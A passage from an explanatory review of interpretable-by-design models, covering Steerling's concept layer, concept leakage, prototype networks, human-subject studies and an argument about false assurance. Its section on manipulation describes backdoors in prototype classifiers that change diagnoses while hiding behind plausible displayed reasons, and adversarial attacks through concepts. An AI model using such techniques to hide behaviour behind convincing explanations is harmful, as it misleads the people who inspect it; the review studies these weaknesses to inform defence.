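According to Guide Labs, adding the concept layer raises a model's loss by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. With a tenfold increase in computation, the loss of the best ordinary autoregressive models fell by about 13%, and that of the best concept models by about 15%. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11% and 15%. The added loss therefore didn't grow over the range the company tested.

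These trends can't continue indefinitely, because the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Guide Labs suggests that the smallest concept models did unusually badly because the concept layer made up 89% of the parameters at the smallest size, compared with only 4% in Steerling. The slopes are therefore a poor guide to how much the concept layer hurts performance in large models. The company did not train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same text for comparison.

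It compared Steerling with six open models of similar size instead. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, and the others averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation and on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. It does show that a model with such a layer can be reasonably capable.

The drop in performance was clearer when Guide Labs removed the residual, so that predictions had to pass through the known and discovered concepts. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, loss was higher without the residual throughout training. On a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy was 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling, and the hybrid concept models have one too.

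### Do representations become less entangled?

The claim that larger models are less entangled rests mostly on the independence loss. Guide Labs calculates the covariance between each coordinate of k̂ and each coordinate of û, then averages the squares. This compares all the known concepts with all the discovered ones, so it can't detect interconcept leakage between two known concepts. The loss also depends on the size of the coordinates. Halving all of them in both parts would divide it by 16, but the parts would be just as strongly correlated.

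The two forecasts of Steerling's independence loss were also far apart: 2.16 from computation alone, which was Guide Labs' forecast, and 0.62 from model size and training text. The actual loss was 1.55, and the company emphasises that this was better than the 2.16 it had forecast. But the formula behind the 0.62 forecast fitted the small diffusion models better, explaining 94% of the variation between them compared with 75%. By that forecast, Steerling was more entangled than expected.

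More training did not always reduce entanglement within a single model either. The independence loss stayed low for about the first two thirds of Steerling's main training run, then climbed to around 2.7. Guide Labs attributes the rise to hiding more of the text from the model and increasingly replacing the true concept labels in the concept layer with the model's own predictions. A later stage with an additional penalty lowered the loss to 1.55, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.86, even though the ordinary independence penalties still applied.

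Larger models may have done better partly because they had more dimensions per concept. Every model used the same list of concepts, but the hidden state grew from 320 dimensions in the smallest model to 3,840 in the largest in the scaling study. Theory and toy experiments suggest that features overlap less when the same number of them share more dimensions. Guide Labs hopes to extend the list to millions of concepts, and the improvement might disappear if the list grew as fast as the models.

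#### More concepts than dimensions

Guide Labs says that Steerling learns disentangled representations "by construction". The scaling study adds that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. But features can each have their own direction and still be in superposition, as the five features arranged in a pentagon are in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Steerling has 134,928 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, so their directions can't all be orthogonal either.

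The discovered concepts have even less room, because Guide Labs saves memory by building all 101,196 of their vectors from only 256 basic directions. By the overlap formula for crowded layers, a typical pair must overlap by at least about 0.06, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. That is small, but Steerling can use 128 discovered concepts at once. If their directions were random and all were active at strength 1, the other 127 would typically shift a reading of any one concept from the sum by about 0.7, compared with its true value of 1.

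An individual concept can still be easy to interpret, because its detector outputs a separate number. But the output layer receives only the sum, in which the concepts overlap, so changing one concept also changes the values measured along the directions of many others. Steerling's concept directions overlap despite having names, though the names are an advantage over an ordinary network.

#### When word prediction shaped the concepts

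One of Guide Labs' smaller experiments bears more directly on whether training pressure erodes the labels. The company trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models that differed only in how often the output layer received the true concept labels instead of the detectors' predictions. Both models started with the true labels every time, but that share then fell to half in one and to zero in the other.

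The two models predicted text equally well, but known concept alignment reached about 3.7 in the first and levelled off at about 2.6 in the second. Training to predict words evidently weakened the match between vectors and names when the model could use its own concept values freely. This is consistent with leakage, but less accurate detectors could also have made the vectors harder to learn. The order of training seems to matter, since Steerling's training dropped the true labels completely at a later stage and its alignment did not fall.

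### An outside comparison of residual designs

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, trained small language models with the GPT-2 design on simple children's stories. They compared an ordinary model with four concept models: one with no residual, one with a free residual, one designed like Steerling, and one with a residual they call isolated. The 623 concepts came from a process like the one Guide Labs had used.

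They changed the concept values and measured how far the probabilities of the next word piece moved:

| Design | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| No residual | More than ten times that of the ordinary model | The standard for comparison |
| Free residual | Within a small factor of the ordinary model | About a third of the standard |
| Steerling-like | Within a small factor of the ordinary model | The weakest, using a different kind of change |
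| Isolated residual | The lowest of the four | About two thirds of the standard |

All four recognised their concepts accurately, so recognition can't explain why corrections had such different effects.

A free residual can weaken the effect of a correction by supplying the same information as the concept. Suppose a good prediction for "The puppy wagged its" needs 3 extra points for "tail". Without a residual, the "dogs" concept has to supply all 3. With a free residual, the concept might supply 1 point and the residual, which can detect the puppy directly, the other 2. The prediction is equally good either way, so the training loss doesn't favour the first arrangement. But when a user sets "dogs" to absent, the score falls by 1 instead of 3, because the residual still supplies its 2 points.

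To isolate the residual, Barbiero and colleagues train the concept part on a separate prediction loss and block the residual's errors from changing it. The concept part therefore learns to predict as well as it can on its own, and the residual learns to correct the remaining errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues achieved a similar effect by training their correction term last. Barbiero and colleagues also add a training term that encourages changes to a concept to affect the output scores equally whether the residual is on or off, and in their test the effects were the same.

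The residual can still outweigh the concepts. If it adds 10 points to the score for "tail" and correcting the "dogs" concept removes 3, the predicted word may not change. Switching off the isolated residual raised perplexity to about the level of the model with no residual. The readable part is therefore a poor language model by itself, and most good predictions need information from the unlabelled part.

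The result for the Steerling-like model is harder to interpret. The researchers changed the concept values directly in the other three models, but in this one they added concept vectors to early layers of the Transformer, as Guide Labs does, so later layers could change or weaken the effect. This model had the weakest average effect but showed the largest difference when the researchers switched whole groups of related concepts on and off. Suppressing a group reduced the probability of its words almost to zero, and adding it raised that probability to about the same level as in the model without a residual.

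The comparison has its own conflict of interest, because the researchers designed the isolated model themselves. It is also not fully independent of Guide Labs, which thanks Pietro Barbiero for feedback on the scaling study. And 623 concepts are far too few to show how a model with more than 100,000 would behave. But the loss of control in the model with a free residual has a clear mechanism that doesn't depend on model size.

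### Tests of Steerling itself

Barbiero and colleagues also tested the full Steerling-8B. They measured how well the most active known concepts explained the prediction's sensitivity to changes in the hidden state. With about 500 of these concepts, 1.5% of the total, the unexplained part fell below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that predictions depend almost entirely on these concepts.

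That conclusion is probably too broad. The calculation left out the discovered concepts, and apparently the residual as well. Keeping only the 16 most active concepts reduced the unexplained part to zero, which couldn't have happened if the residual had still been passing on the rest of the hidden state. The test therefore seems to show that the known part of the prediction depends on about 500 concepts, but not how much of the whole prediction the known part accounts for. Using only 16 concepts also made predictions worse.

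Guide Labs tested whether adding a concept's vector to the hidden state would steer the text towards that concept. After the main training run, it compared this method with naming the concept in the prompt, using 72 random concepts. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did (1.07 versus 0.91), but the text quality was much lower (0.97 versus 1.59). About a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. The company links this problem to less frequent concepts.

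Such failures are possible because a concept's detector and its vector are separate parts of the network. Adding the vector for "football" may not make the football detector respond. Guide Labs later trained Steerling to respond to added vectors, using 400 million word pieces, each with its own concept labels. In the finished model, the concept score rose to 1.25 and the text quality score to 1.06.

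## Tests under manipulation and changed data

Some of the clearest evidence about tampering comes from prototype networks, another kind of image classifier meant to be transparent by design. An encoder turns each small patch of a photograph into a vector. The network compares these vectors with stored ones, called prototypes, and a linear head adds up the weighted similarity scores to choose a class. To explain an answer, the software shows patches of the photograph next to the training patches that the prototypes came from. For example, it might show the wing of an unknown bird beside the similar wing of a known blackbird. This comparison explains the answer only if patches with similar vectors also look alike to people, and the encoder that produces the vectors is as opaque as any other network.

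### Birds that resemble cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how much the accuracy of such a network depends on sensible examples. They altered trained classifiers for 200 bird species so that the prototypes came from photographs of cars, or of birds from species outside the dataset. The table gives accuracy on bird photographs, averaged over five runs:

| Encoder | Original prototypes | Birds of other species | Cars |
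|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the two larger encoders, switching to cars lowered performance by at most 2.5 points. One altered model identified a seabird mainly by the likeness between its eye and a car's headlight, which it scored at 3.23 out of a possible 4. It matched blue birds to blue car parts.

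The classification head can work with any numbers that distinguish the species, even if the pictures beside them don't make sense. Similarly, Wang and Paschke found that random dictionary phrases worked well as concepts.

Most users would notice a headlight displayed as a reason for classifying a bird. The unfamiliar birds are more worrying because users could easily accept them as reasons. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are at most explainable, not interpretable. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that high accuracy is not evidence for the displayed likeness. It doesn't show that the likeness is equally misleading in an unaltered network.

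Another test used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that change a model's answer when the input contains a particular mark. The models were PIP-Nets, a type of prototype network, and they classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone x-rays as normal or abnormal. In one version, the displayed reasons were meant to stay the same when the mark was present, and the mark changed 75% to 91% of answers, depending on the data and encoder. In another, the displayed reasons were free to change with the answer and could seem to support the wrong diagnosis, and the mark changed 78% to 97% of answers. The most vulnerable skin lesion model was 87.6% accurate both before and after the tampering, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it.

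Inspecting all the prototypes would not have revealed the manipulation either, because the images that illustrate them don't contain the mark. Sometimes the concealment failed and the display highlighted the mark. Baniecki and Biecek measured how much the explanations changed on average, but not how often a doctor would have noticed something wrong.

These attacks required full access to the model and its training data. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) considers attackers who cannot see a model's parameters. Prototype networks that read ballots were as vulnerable as ordinary networks, judged by accuracy alone. The attacks were aimed only at changing the networks' answers, so the reasons displayed with those answers might still have alerted an election official.

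### Concept labels as a defence

Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. Labels fix what each unit is supposed to mean, so an attacker can't replace its examples with unrelated images, such as pictures of cars. A doctor can also check the statement "bone spur present" against an x-ray more easily than an unnamed highlighted patch. They argue that if the model relies on a shortcut, it will at least be a named one.

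They didn't test any of this on a concept bottleneck model. The argument about shortcuts also assumes that each unit encodes only its named concept, since a leaky "red wing" unit can carry an unnamed shortcut. They wrote that nobody had studied backdoors in concept bottlenecks, but *CAT* (2024) had already reported some that kept performance high on unaltered data. Labels make a false reason easier to check, but they don't prevent one. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks that remove a displayed concept, add a false one, or do both without changing the predicted class.

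### Correct concepts on unfamiliar images

Displayed reasons can also fail without an attacker, when the data change. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added black and white specks to bird photographs, affecting at most 10% of the pixel values. They then corrected the models' concepts, as a person who could still recognise the bird might do. These are the accuracies for three designs trained on clean photographs with the full list of 112 concepts:

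| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard soft bottleneck | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

The noise severely reduced the accuracy of all three models' uncorrected predictions. Corrections restored accuracy in the two models without a residual path, because once a person has entered every concept, the head receives nothing else from the photograph. In the third model, the residual path still passes information from the photograph to the head after the corrections. That path was trained on clean images to add to each species' score, and noisy images give it values unlike any in its training.

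Suppose the correct concepts put the right species 2 points ahead of its nearest rival, and on clean photographs the residual never changes this lead by more than 1 point. If noise makes the residual subtract 3 points from the lead, the rival wins by 1 point even though every displayed concept is correct.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. It also affects concept embedding models, whose vectors still depend on the image after someone corrects a concept. Removing all the extra information would lower accuracy on clean images whenever the concept list is incomplete.

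#### Turning down the leaked information

Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a residual part, which depends on the image x. The vector for "concept i is present" is

cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(x),

where c̄ᵢ⁺ is the fixed part, rᵢ⁺(x) is the residual, and H(p̂ᵢ) is the uncertainty in bits of the model's own prediction of the concept. The vector for "absent" has the same form. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.99, it uses 92% of the residual. At 0.7 it uses 12%, and at 0.5 none. This works because the models' concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images. The training objective also includes the loss on the answer when the head receives only the fixed parts, chosen by the true concepts, so that the model still works without the residuals.

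On clean images, MixCEM was at most about two percentage points less accurate than the best concept model in each of six tasks. Its advantage appeared after the models' concept predictions were corrected. When the researchers kept only 10% of the concepts for a set of animal photographs and added noise, MixCEMs were up to 48 points more accurate than concept embedding models after both received corrections. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, the advantage was up to about 20 points.

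MixCEM preserves the benefit of human corrections much better than it preserves the accuracy of the original predictions. When the models used a quarter of the bird concepts and specks affected 5% of pixel values, MixCEM was 29.7% accurate before any corrections, compared with 24.1% for a concept embedding model. Both had reached about 74% on clean photographs. A person also can't correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable. Because the method depends on uncertainty, it would offer little protection against a change that left the model confident but wrong.

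### Shortcuts that survive deletion

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested for shortcuts using bird photographs with artificial backgrounds. Yellow-headed blackbirds always appeared on aircraft carriers in the training images, but in saunas in the test images. With the full concept list and no corrections, standard bottlenecks performed better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds. The researchers suggest that fixed concept representations can hold less information about the background.

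Readable concepts might also help people find shortcuts and delete them. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to do this. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains land birds and water birds whose backgrounds usually match their type. The people inspected the concepts of post-hoc bottlenecks and PIP-Nets and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as "beach". The table shows accuracy on the worst-served group, such as water birds photographed on land:

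| Treatment | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 71.9% | 84.5% | 52.4% |
| Deleting concepts | 13.9% | 74.4% | 73.9% | 55.0% |
| Deleting and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% | 84.4% | 53.3% |
| Deleting and CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% | 89.3% | 57.3% |

(MetaShift is another image collection with known misleading correlations.)

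Deleting concepts helped the PIP-Nets slightly but made the post-hoc models worse. The PIP-Nets had 100 to 200 concepts, while the post-hoc models had only about 10 to 30. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the post-hoc models had relied on the shortcut at the expense of useful concepts and had little else to use after the deletion.

Ordinary retraining brought the shortcut back. A post-hoc model that had relied on "beach", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise water birds now relied on "sea" and "water". For land birds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". The researchers had retrained only the head, so the replacement concepts must already have been on the list. The background still helped predict the bird type in the training data, so the head came to use the remaining concepts that described it.

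The researchers' own method, CBDebug, makes the shortcut less useful during retraining. It uses the model's scores for the deleted concepts to estimate which photographs fit the shortcut. Photographs that don't fit, such as one of a water bird in front of grass, get more weight in retraining. The method also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into some of the other photographs, without changing the labels. After retraining, the post-hoc model's main concepts for water birds described beaks, bodies and plumage.

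The repair was incomplete, since an accuracy of 51.9% is about what guessing between two types of bird would give. The standard deviation across debugging sessions was 16 points. Changing the weights alone did about as well, at 55.6%. On a set of face photographs, where a language model chose the concepts to delete, the worst group's accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

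### Which problems ordinary networks share

Ordinary networks are also sensitive to noise, learn shortcuts and can contain backdoors. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers shouldn't blame leakage for shortcuts, since these are a general limitation of deep networks, but accepts that leakage may severely weaken corrections when data change. Only readable designs have that weakness, because ordinary networks have no labelled concepts to correct. Only readable designs can have a backdoor that is hidden behind a plausible explanation built into the model. They also have an advantage, because the people who deleted "beach" could see a shortcut that would have been hidden in an ordinary network.

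In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a concept layer itself makes answers less stable. They compared ordinary classifiers with post-hoc bottlenecks that used the same encoder. A separate image generator produced the test pictures, so the researchers could make small random changes to a picture or flip named concepts in it. On birds, the bottleneck changed its answer more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength of random change, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference with five flipped concepts was statistically significant. On an easier task with ten everyday classes, both models almost always kept their answers.

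Deliberate attacks gave more mixed results. The bottleneck withstood general attacks on the picture better than the ordinary classifier did, but it was more vulnerable to attacks that worked through the concepts. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether concept bottlenecks make models more robust. Their comparison used only generated images on which both models initially agreed, and it did not cover bottlenecks trained end to end.

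Some prototype designs are less fragile. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), classifiers that choose the class of the nearest prototype can compete with networks whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) found that prototypes helped keep a language model's predictions stable when a text's wording changed but its meaning did not.

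### From worst cases to ordinary use

A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often that failure happens by accident. An attacker searches for the rare change that does the most damage, and most users will never encounter one. Failures that occur without tampering are more informative about ordinary use. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) cites a finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that image compression artifacts can cause problems for the original prototype network. Compression is routine, so such a model could give different explanations for two copies of the same photograph.

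*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) describes another failure that can occur without an attacker. Unless training prevents it, the prototypes tend to concentrate on the single most distinctive region of an object, so a display of five matching patches may show the same piece of evidence five times.

PIP-Net is meant to abstain when an image is unlike its training data. But when Baniecki and Biecek gave bird photographs to models trained on skin lesions or bone x-rays, the models classed about 65% of the photographs as familiar and never abstained.

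## Studies of users, and whether partial transparency is worse than admitted opacity

A leaky concept or a misleading prototype does harm only if somebody relies on it. Experiments with people can show whether a readable display makes users more likely to notice a model's mistakes or more willing to accept them.

### Concept bottlenecks as advisers

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such displays on 705 people. Of these, 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten.

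People worked under one of four conditions. Some had no help, and some saw only the model's answer. Others also saw six concepts, in boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. The last group could click on the boxes to change them and see whether the model's answer changed. The odds ratios in the table compare each group's odds of a right answer with those of people who had no help:

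| Help | Accuracy, emails | Odds ratio, emails | Accuracy, birds | Odds ratio, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | – | 73% | – |
| Answer only | 81% | 1.44 | 79% | 1.42 |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 1.75 | 82% | 1.85 |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 1.65 | 83% | 1.98 |

Every kind of help made a statistically significant difference on emails, but only the kinds that included concepts did on birds. Adding concepts to the answer raised people's performance by at most four points, and this increase was not significant in either task. This fits a meta-analysis cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which found that AI help improves people's performance but that adding explanations to predictions does not improve it further.

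Responses to the two items that the model got wrong show how far people relied on bad advice. Each item had only two possible answers, so anyone who got one of these wrong gave the same answer as the model. On emails, 45% of responses matched the model's wrong answer when people saw only that answer, compared with 32% when they also saw fixed concepts. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and there was no significant difference for the group with changeable concepts.

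The concepts gave no such protection on the bird task. The group with changeable concepts followed the wrong advice 40% of the time. Judging from the overall scores, the other two groups with help did so about half the time, and people without help made the same mistakes roughly 30% of the time. None of these differences was significant. Neither task, then, provides good evidence that concepts made people more gullible than a bare answer did.

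Bogani and colleagues had to warn participants that the same combination of boxes could lead to different answers, because the boxes showed only whether each concept was detected, while the head received a value between −1 and 1. Suppose "white throat" counts towards one species and "warm-coloured chest" counts equally towards the other. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 favour the first species, and swapping them favours the second, but both boxes are blue either way. Users also could not confirm a weakly detected concept they were sure about, because a click could only reverse it.

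The experiment did not test how people cope with a leaky model, because Bogani and colleagues used independent training.

### What people do with corrections

Simulated experts enter the true value of every concept they are asked about, but real users are more selective. In the bird task, people changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. In the email task, the figures were 22% and 9%.

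On birds, people were right about 88% of the photographs where they had changed a concept and 79% of the others. On emails, changing concepts made no significant difference. One likely reason is that concepts such as "operational tone" are matters of opinion. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails.

About 35% of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly better than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer. But this removes the less engaged people from one group and keeps them in the other. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the same exclusion had no comparable effect on emails. However, it also raised the odds ratio on emails, from 1.65 to 2.04, compared with a rise from 1.98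 to 2.69 on birds.

An earlier experiment gives less reason to expect corrections to help. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played blackjack and 12 dermatology clinicians diagnosed skin lesions, all with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Blackjack players who changed the model's concepts agreed with it more often, but their moves were not significantly better.

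The clinicians made 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate, but not the diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not weigh the concepts as the clinicians did. Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections had worked much better, but their expert could set every concept, while the clinicians changed only two or three per image.

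When clinicians left the model's concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model on 82% of images, although it was right on only 70% of images overall. Furby and colleagues interpret this as too much trust, but the model may have been right more often on the images where clinicians changed nothing, because they probably changed concepts mainly where they doubted it.

### How many concepts people can use

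Six concepts is a short list compared with the 112 in the original bird model and the 33,732 labeled concepts in Steerling-8B. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and then to guess which of four classes a model had chosen. A comparison group saw example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

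| Explanation | Time per photograph | Present concepts that people recognised | Model's choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17 seconds | 72% | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 28 seconds | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46 seconds | 57% | 64% |
| Example photographs | 12 seconds | – | 60% |

(For the concept groups, the last column is the class that the explanation would give if people's own concept marks were correct.)

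People took more time and overlooked more when the list of concepts was longer, and even the short list was barely better than examples. When people could choose a length, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32.

Designers can reduce leakage by lengthening the concept list, which leaves less information for the units to leak, but people can't use a list of several hundred concepts. They could show only the concepts that mattered most for a given answer, but then the display would be partial even if the model had no leakage.

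### Seeing a model's weights and missing its errors

In the experiments described so far, people saw only part of how a model worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed some people a complete model. In four experiments, about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple weighted sum. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted prices, which were the same for both groups.

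People who saw a model with two weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its advice on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who used an eight-input model whose workings were hidden, although following it would have improved their estimates.

The more worrying result concerned an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. In the third, everyone wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people warned that the apartment was unusual.

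Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, a display can make errors harder to notice without making anyone trust the model more. Leakage can't explain the missed errors either, because the weights on the screen were the whole model.

### The false-assurance argument

False assurance is confidence in a model that its visible parts produce and its actual workings do not justify. Someone who thinks that a partly transparent model is worse than one its developer admits to be opaque could argue as follows:

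1. Visible parts raise people's trust in a model.
2. The added trust is greater than those parts justify.
3. People who trust the model more drop other checks.
4. Dropping those checks lets through more faults than inspecting the visible parts catches.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

#### Do visible parts raise trust?

On average, people trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The studies covered many kinds of explanation, most of them not built into the model.

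Some experiments suggest that the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the kinds of help they liked and trusted least.

In the experiments of Bogani and colleagues, however, concepts did not raise overall trust in either task. People who had changed concepts were less inclined to agree that the system would do better than a novice than people who saw only the answer. Seeing a model report a striped chest on a plain bird may well lower people's opinion of it.

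#### Is the added trust unjustified?

Much of the evidence for this premise comes from Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, who ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They tested three image classifiers that were meant to be interpretable by design, and one method, GradCAM, that draws a heatmap to explain an ordinary network. People saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. These are the results for birds:

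| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (ordinary network) | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet (heatmaps) | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree (tree of prototypes) | 66% | 63% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions from every model. They also said they would give up the explanations only for a model 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the larger figure applying to high-risk uses.

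These results show that people were bad at using the explanations to find errors, but not that the explanations made them worse. Kim and colleagues had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so nobody knows how many wrong predictions people would have believed without them. The highest figure was also for the ordinary network with a heatmap, which doesn't support the idea that built-in transparency is especially misleading. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that the display for prototype models left out the similarity scores those models use to classify.

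More direct evidence comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that varied how correct the explanations were. Its 200 participants saw graphs with a highlighted region that was supposed to be the part an AI had used. The highlight overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions without feedback.

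Their predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the result for 85% was inconclusive. People's ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct, so people with flawed explanations could not tell how well they understood the AI. Users of a leaky concept display may have the same problem, since it is also a flawed explanation, but these experiments did not compare a leaky network with a clean one.

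Other results count against the idea that explanations lead people to accept an AI's mistakes. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with the help of an AI. Those who saw explanations quoting the relevant evidence followed wrong advice no more often than those who saw no explanation. The paper suggests that such explanations make inconsistencies easier to spot, at least when the evidence is short. In an experiment with 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that when the AI was wrong, people were right 34% of the time both before and after they saw an explanation.

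Extra trust may even be an improvement. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it. If someone ignores a good model, a display that raises their trust brings that trust closer to the level that the model's performance justifies.

#### Do people drop other checks?

This premise has the least supporting evidence. None of these experiments measured whether developers or regulators test a model less because they can see some of its parts.

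The apartment experiments come closest to supporting the premise, since people who saw the weights seemed to look less carefully at the apartment. But those people had only a few seconds' work to do on each case and no procedure to follow. A hospital or regulator can fix its tests in advance and require them for every model, readable or not. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how institutions behave, and a firm that wants to save money might test readable models less. Reading a display also takes time, and 46 seconds spent on 32 concepts can't be spent on another check.

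#### What partial explanations can catch

The fourth premise requires a comparison with what inspection finds, and inspecting a model's visible parts can reveal faults that ordinary tests would miss. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, wanted an apartment that both of their models would misprice in the same way, but their data contained none. They could see how much the models added for each bathroom, so they invented one. A test on apartments from the same data would not have included this case, and with a hidden model they would have had to find it by trial and error.

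The same weights thus helped people looking for faults and hindered people pricing apartments. Enouen and Galhotra's volunteers were also looking for faults when they noticed concepts such as "beach" in a bird classifier. Inspection seems more likely to help when the user's task is to look for faults.

Espinosa Zarlenga points out that every explanation is partial when the concept list is incomplete. This is an objection to the argument as a whole, because anyone who prefers opacity to every partial explanation would have to reject the cleanest concept bottlenecks along with the leaky ones.

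### A worked comparison with an opaque model

A hypothetical example shows when the fourth premise holds. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and outside tests catch 70% of these faults. With opaque models, the tests catch 35 faulty models and miss 15, or 1.5% of all models.

Suppose the models are partly transparent, and inspecting the visible parts catches 40% of faults, independently of the tests. If the developer tests as carefully as before, inspection catches 6 of the remaining 15 faulty models, and 9 go undetected (0.9%). But if the developer tests less carefully and the tests catch only 40% of faults, they miss 30 faulty models. Inspection catches 12 of those, and 18 go undetected (1.8%), more than the 15 that go undetected when the models are opaque.

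If tests catch a share t of faults, the share that both checks miss is (1 − t) × 0.6. This equals the opaque model's 0.3 when t is 0.5. The share of faults caught by the developer's tests can therefore fall from 70% to 50% before transparency does net harm.

A weaker inspection allows a smaller cut in testing. If it catches only 10% of faults, the break-even point is 67%, so almost any cut lets more faults through.

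The result also depends on whether inspection and tests miss the same faults:

| Faults that inspection catches | Slip through if tests catch 70% | Slip through if tests catch 40% | Break-even for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the tests | 0.9% | 1.8% | 50% |
| Only ones that the tests also catch | 1.5% | 3.0% | 70% |
| Ones that the tests miss, as far as possible | 0% | 1.0% | 30% |

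In the second row, inspection adds nothing, and any cut in testing lets more faults through. Some known faults can escape both inspection and testing, including backdoors in prototype networks and shortcuts hidden in the decimal places of a concept's score. The overpriced apartment belongs in the third row.

The comparison changes again if admitted opacity makes developers more careful. Suppose they test an opaque model so thoroughly that they catch 85% of faults. Only 0.75% of models then slip through with a fault, compared with 0.9% for transparent models, even if developers test the transparent models as much as usual. The important quantity is the difference in testing between the two kinds of model, which no one seems to have measured.

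The argument therefore shows that partial transparency can be worse than admitted opacity, but not that it usually is. It is most convincing where inspection is weak, misses the same problems as the tests, and people use it to justify less testing.

### What a developer would have to disclose

A developer can reduce false assurance by correcting the particular conclusions that people are likely to draw from a display:

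| What a user may conclude | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| The labels are right | The error rate of each concept, on data like the user's own |
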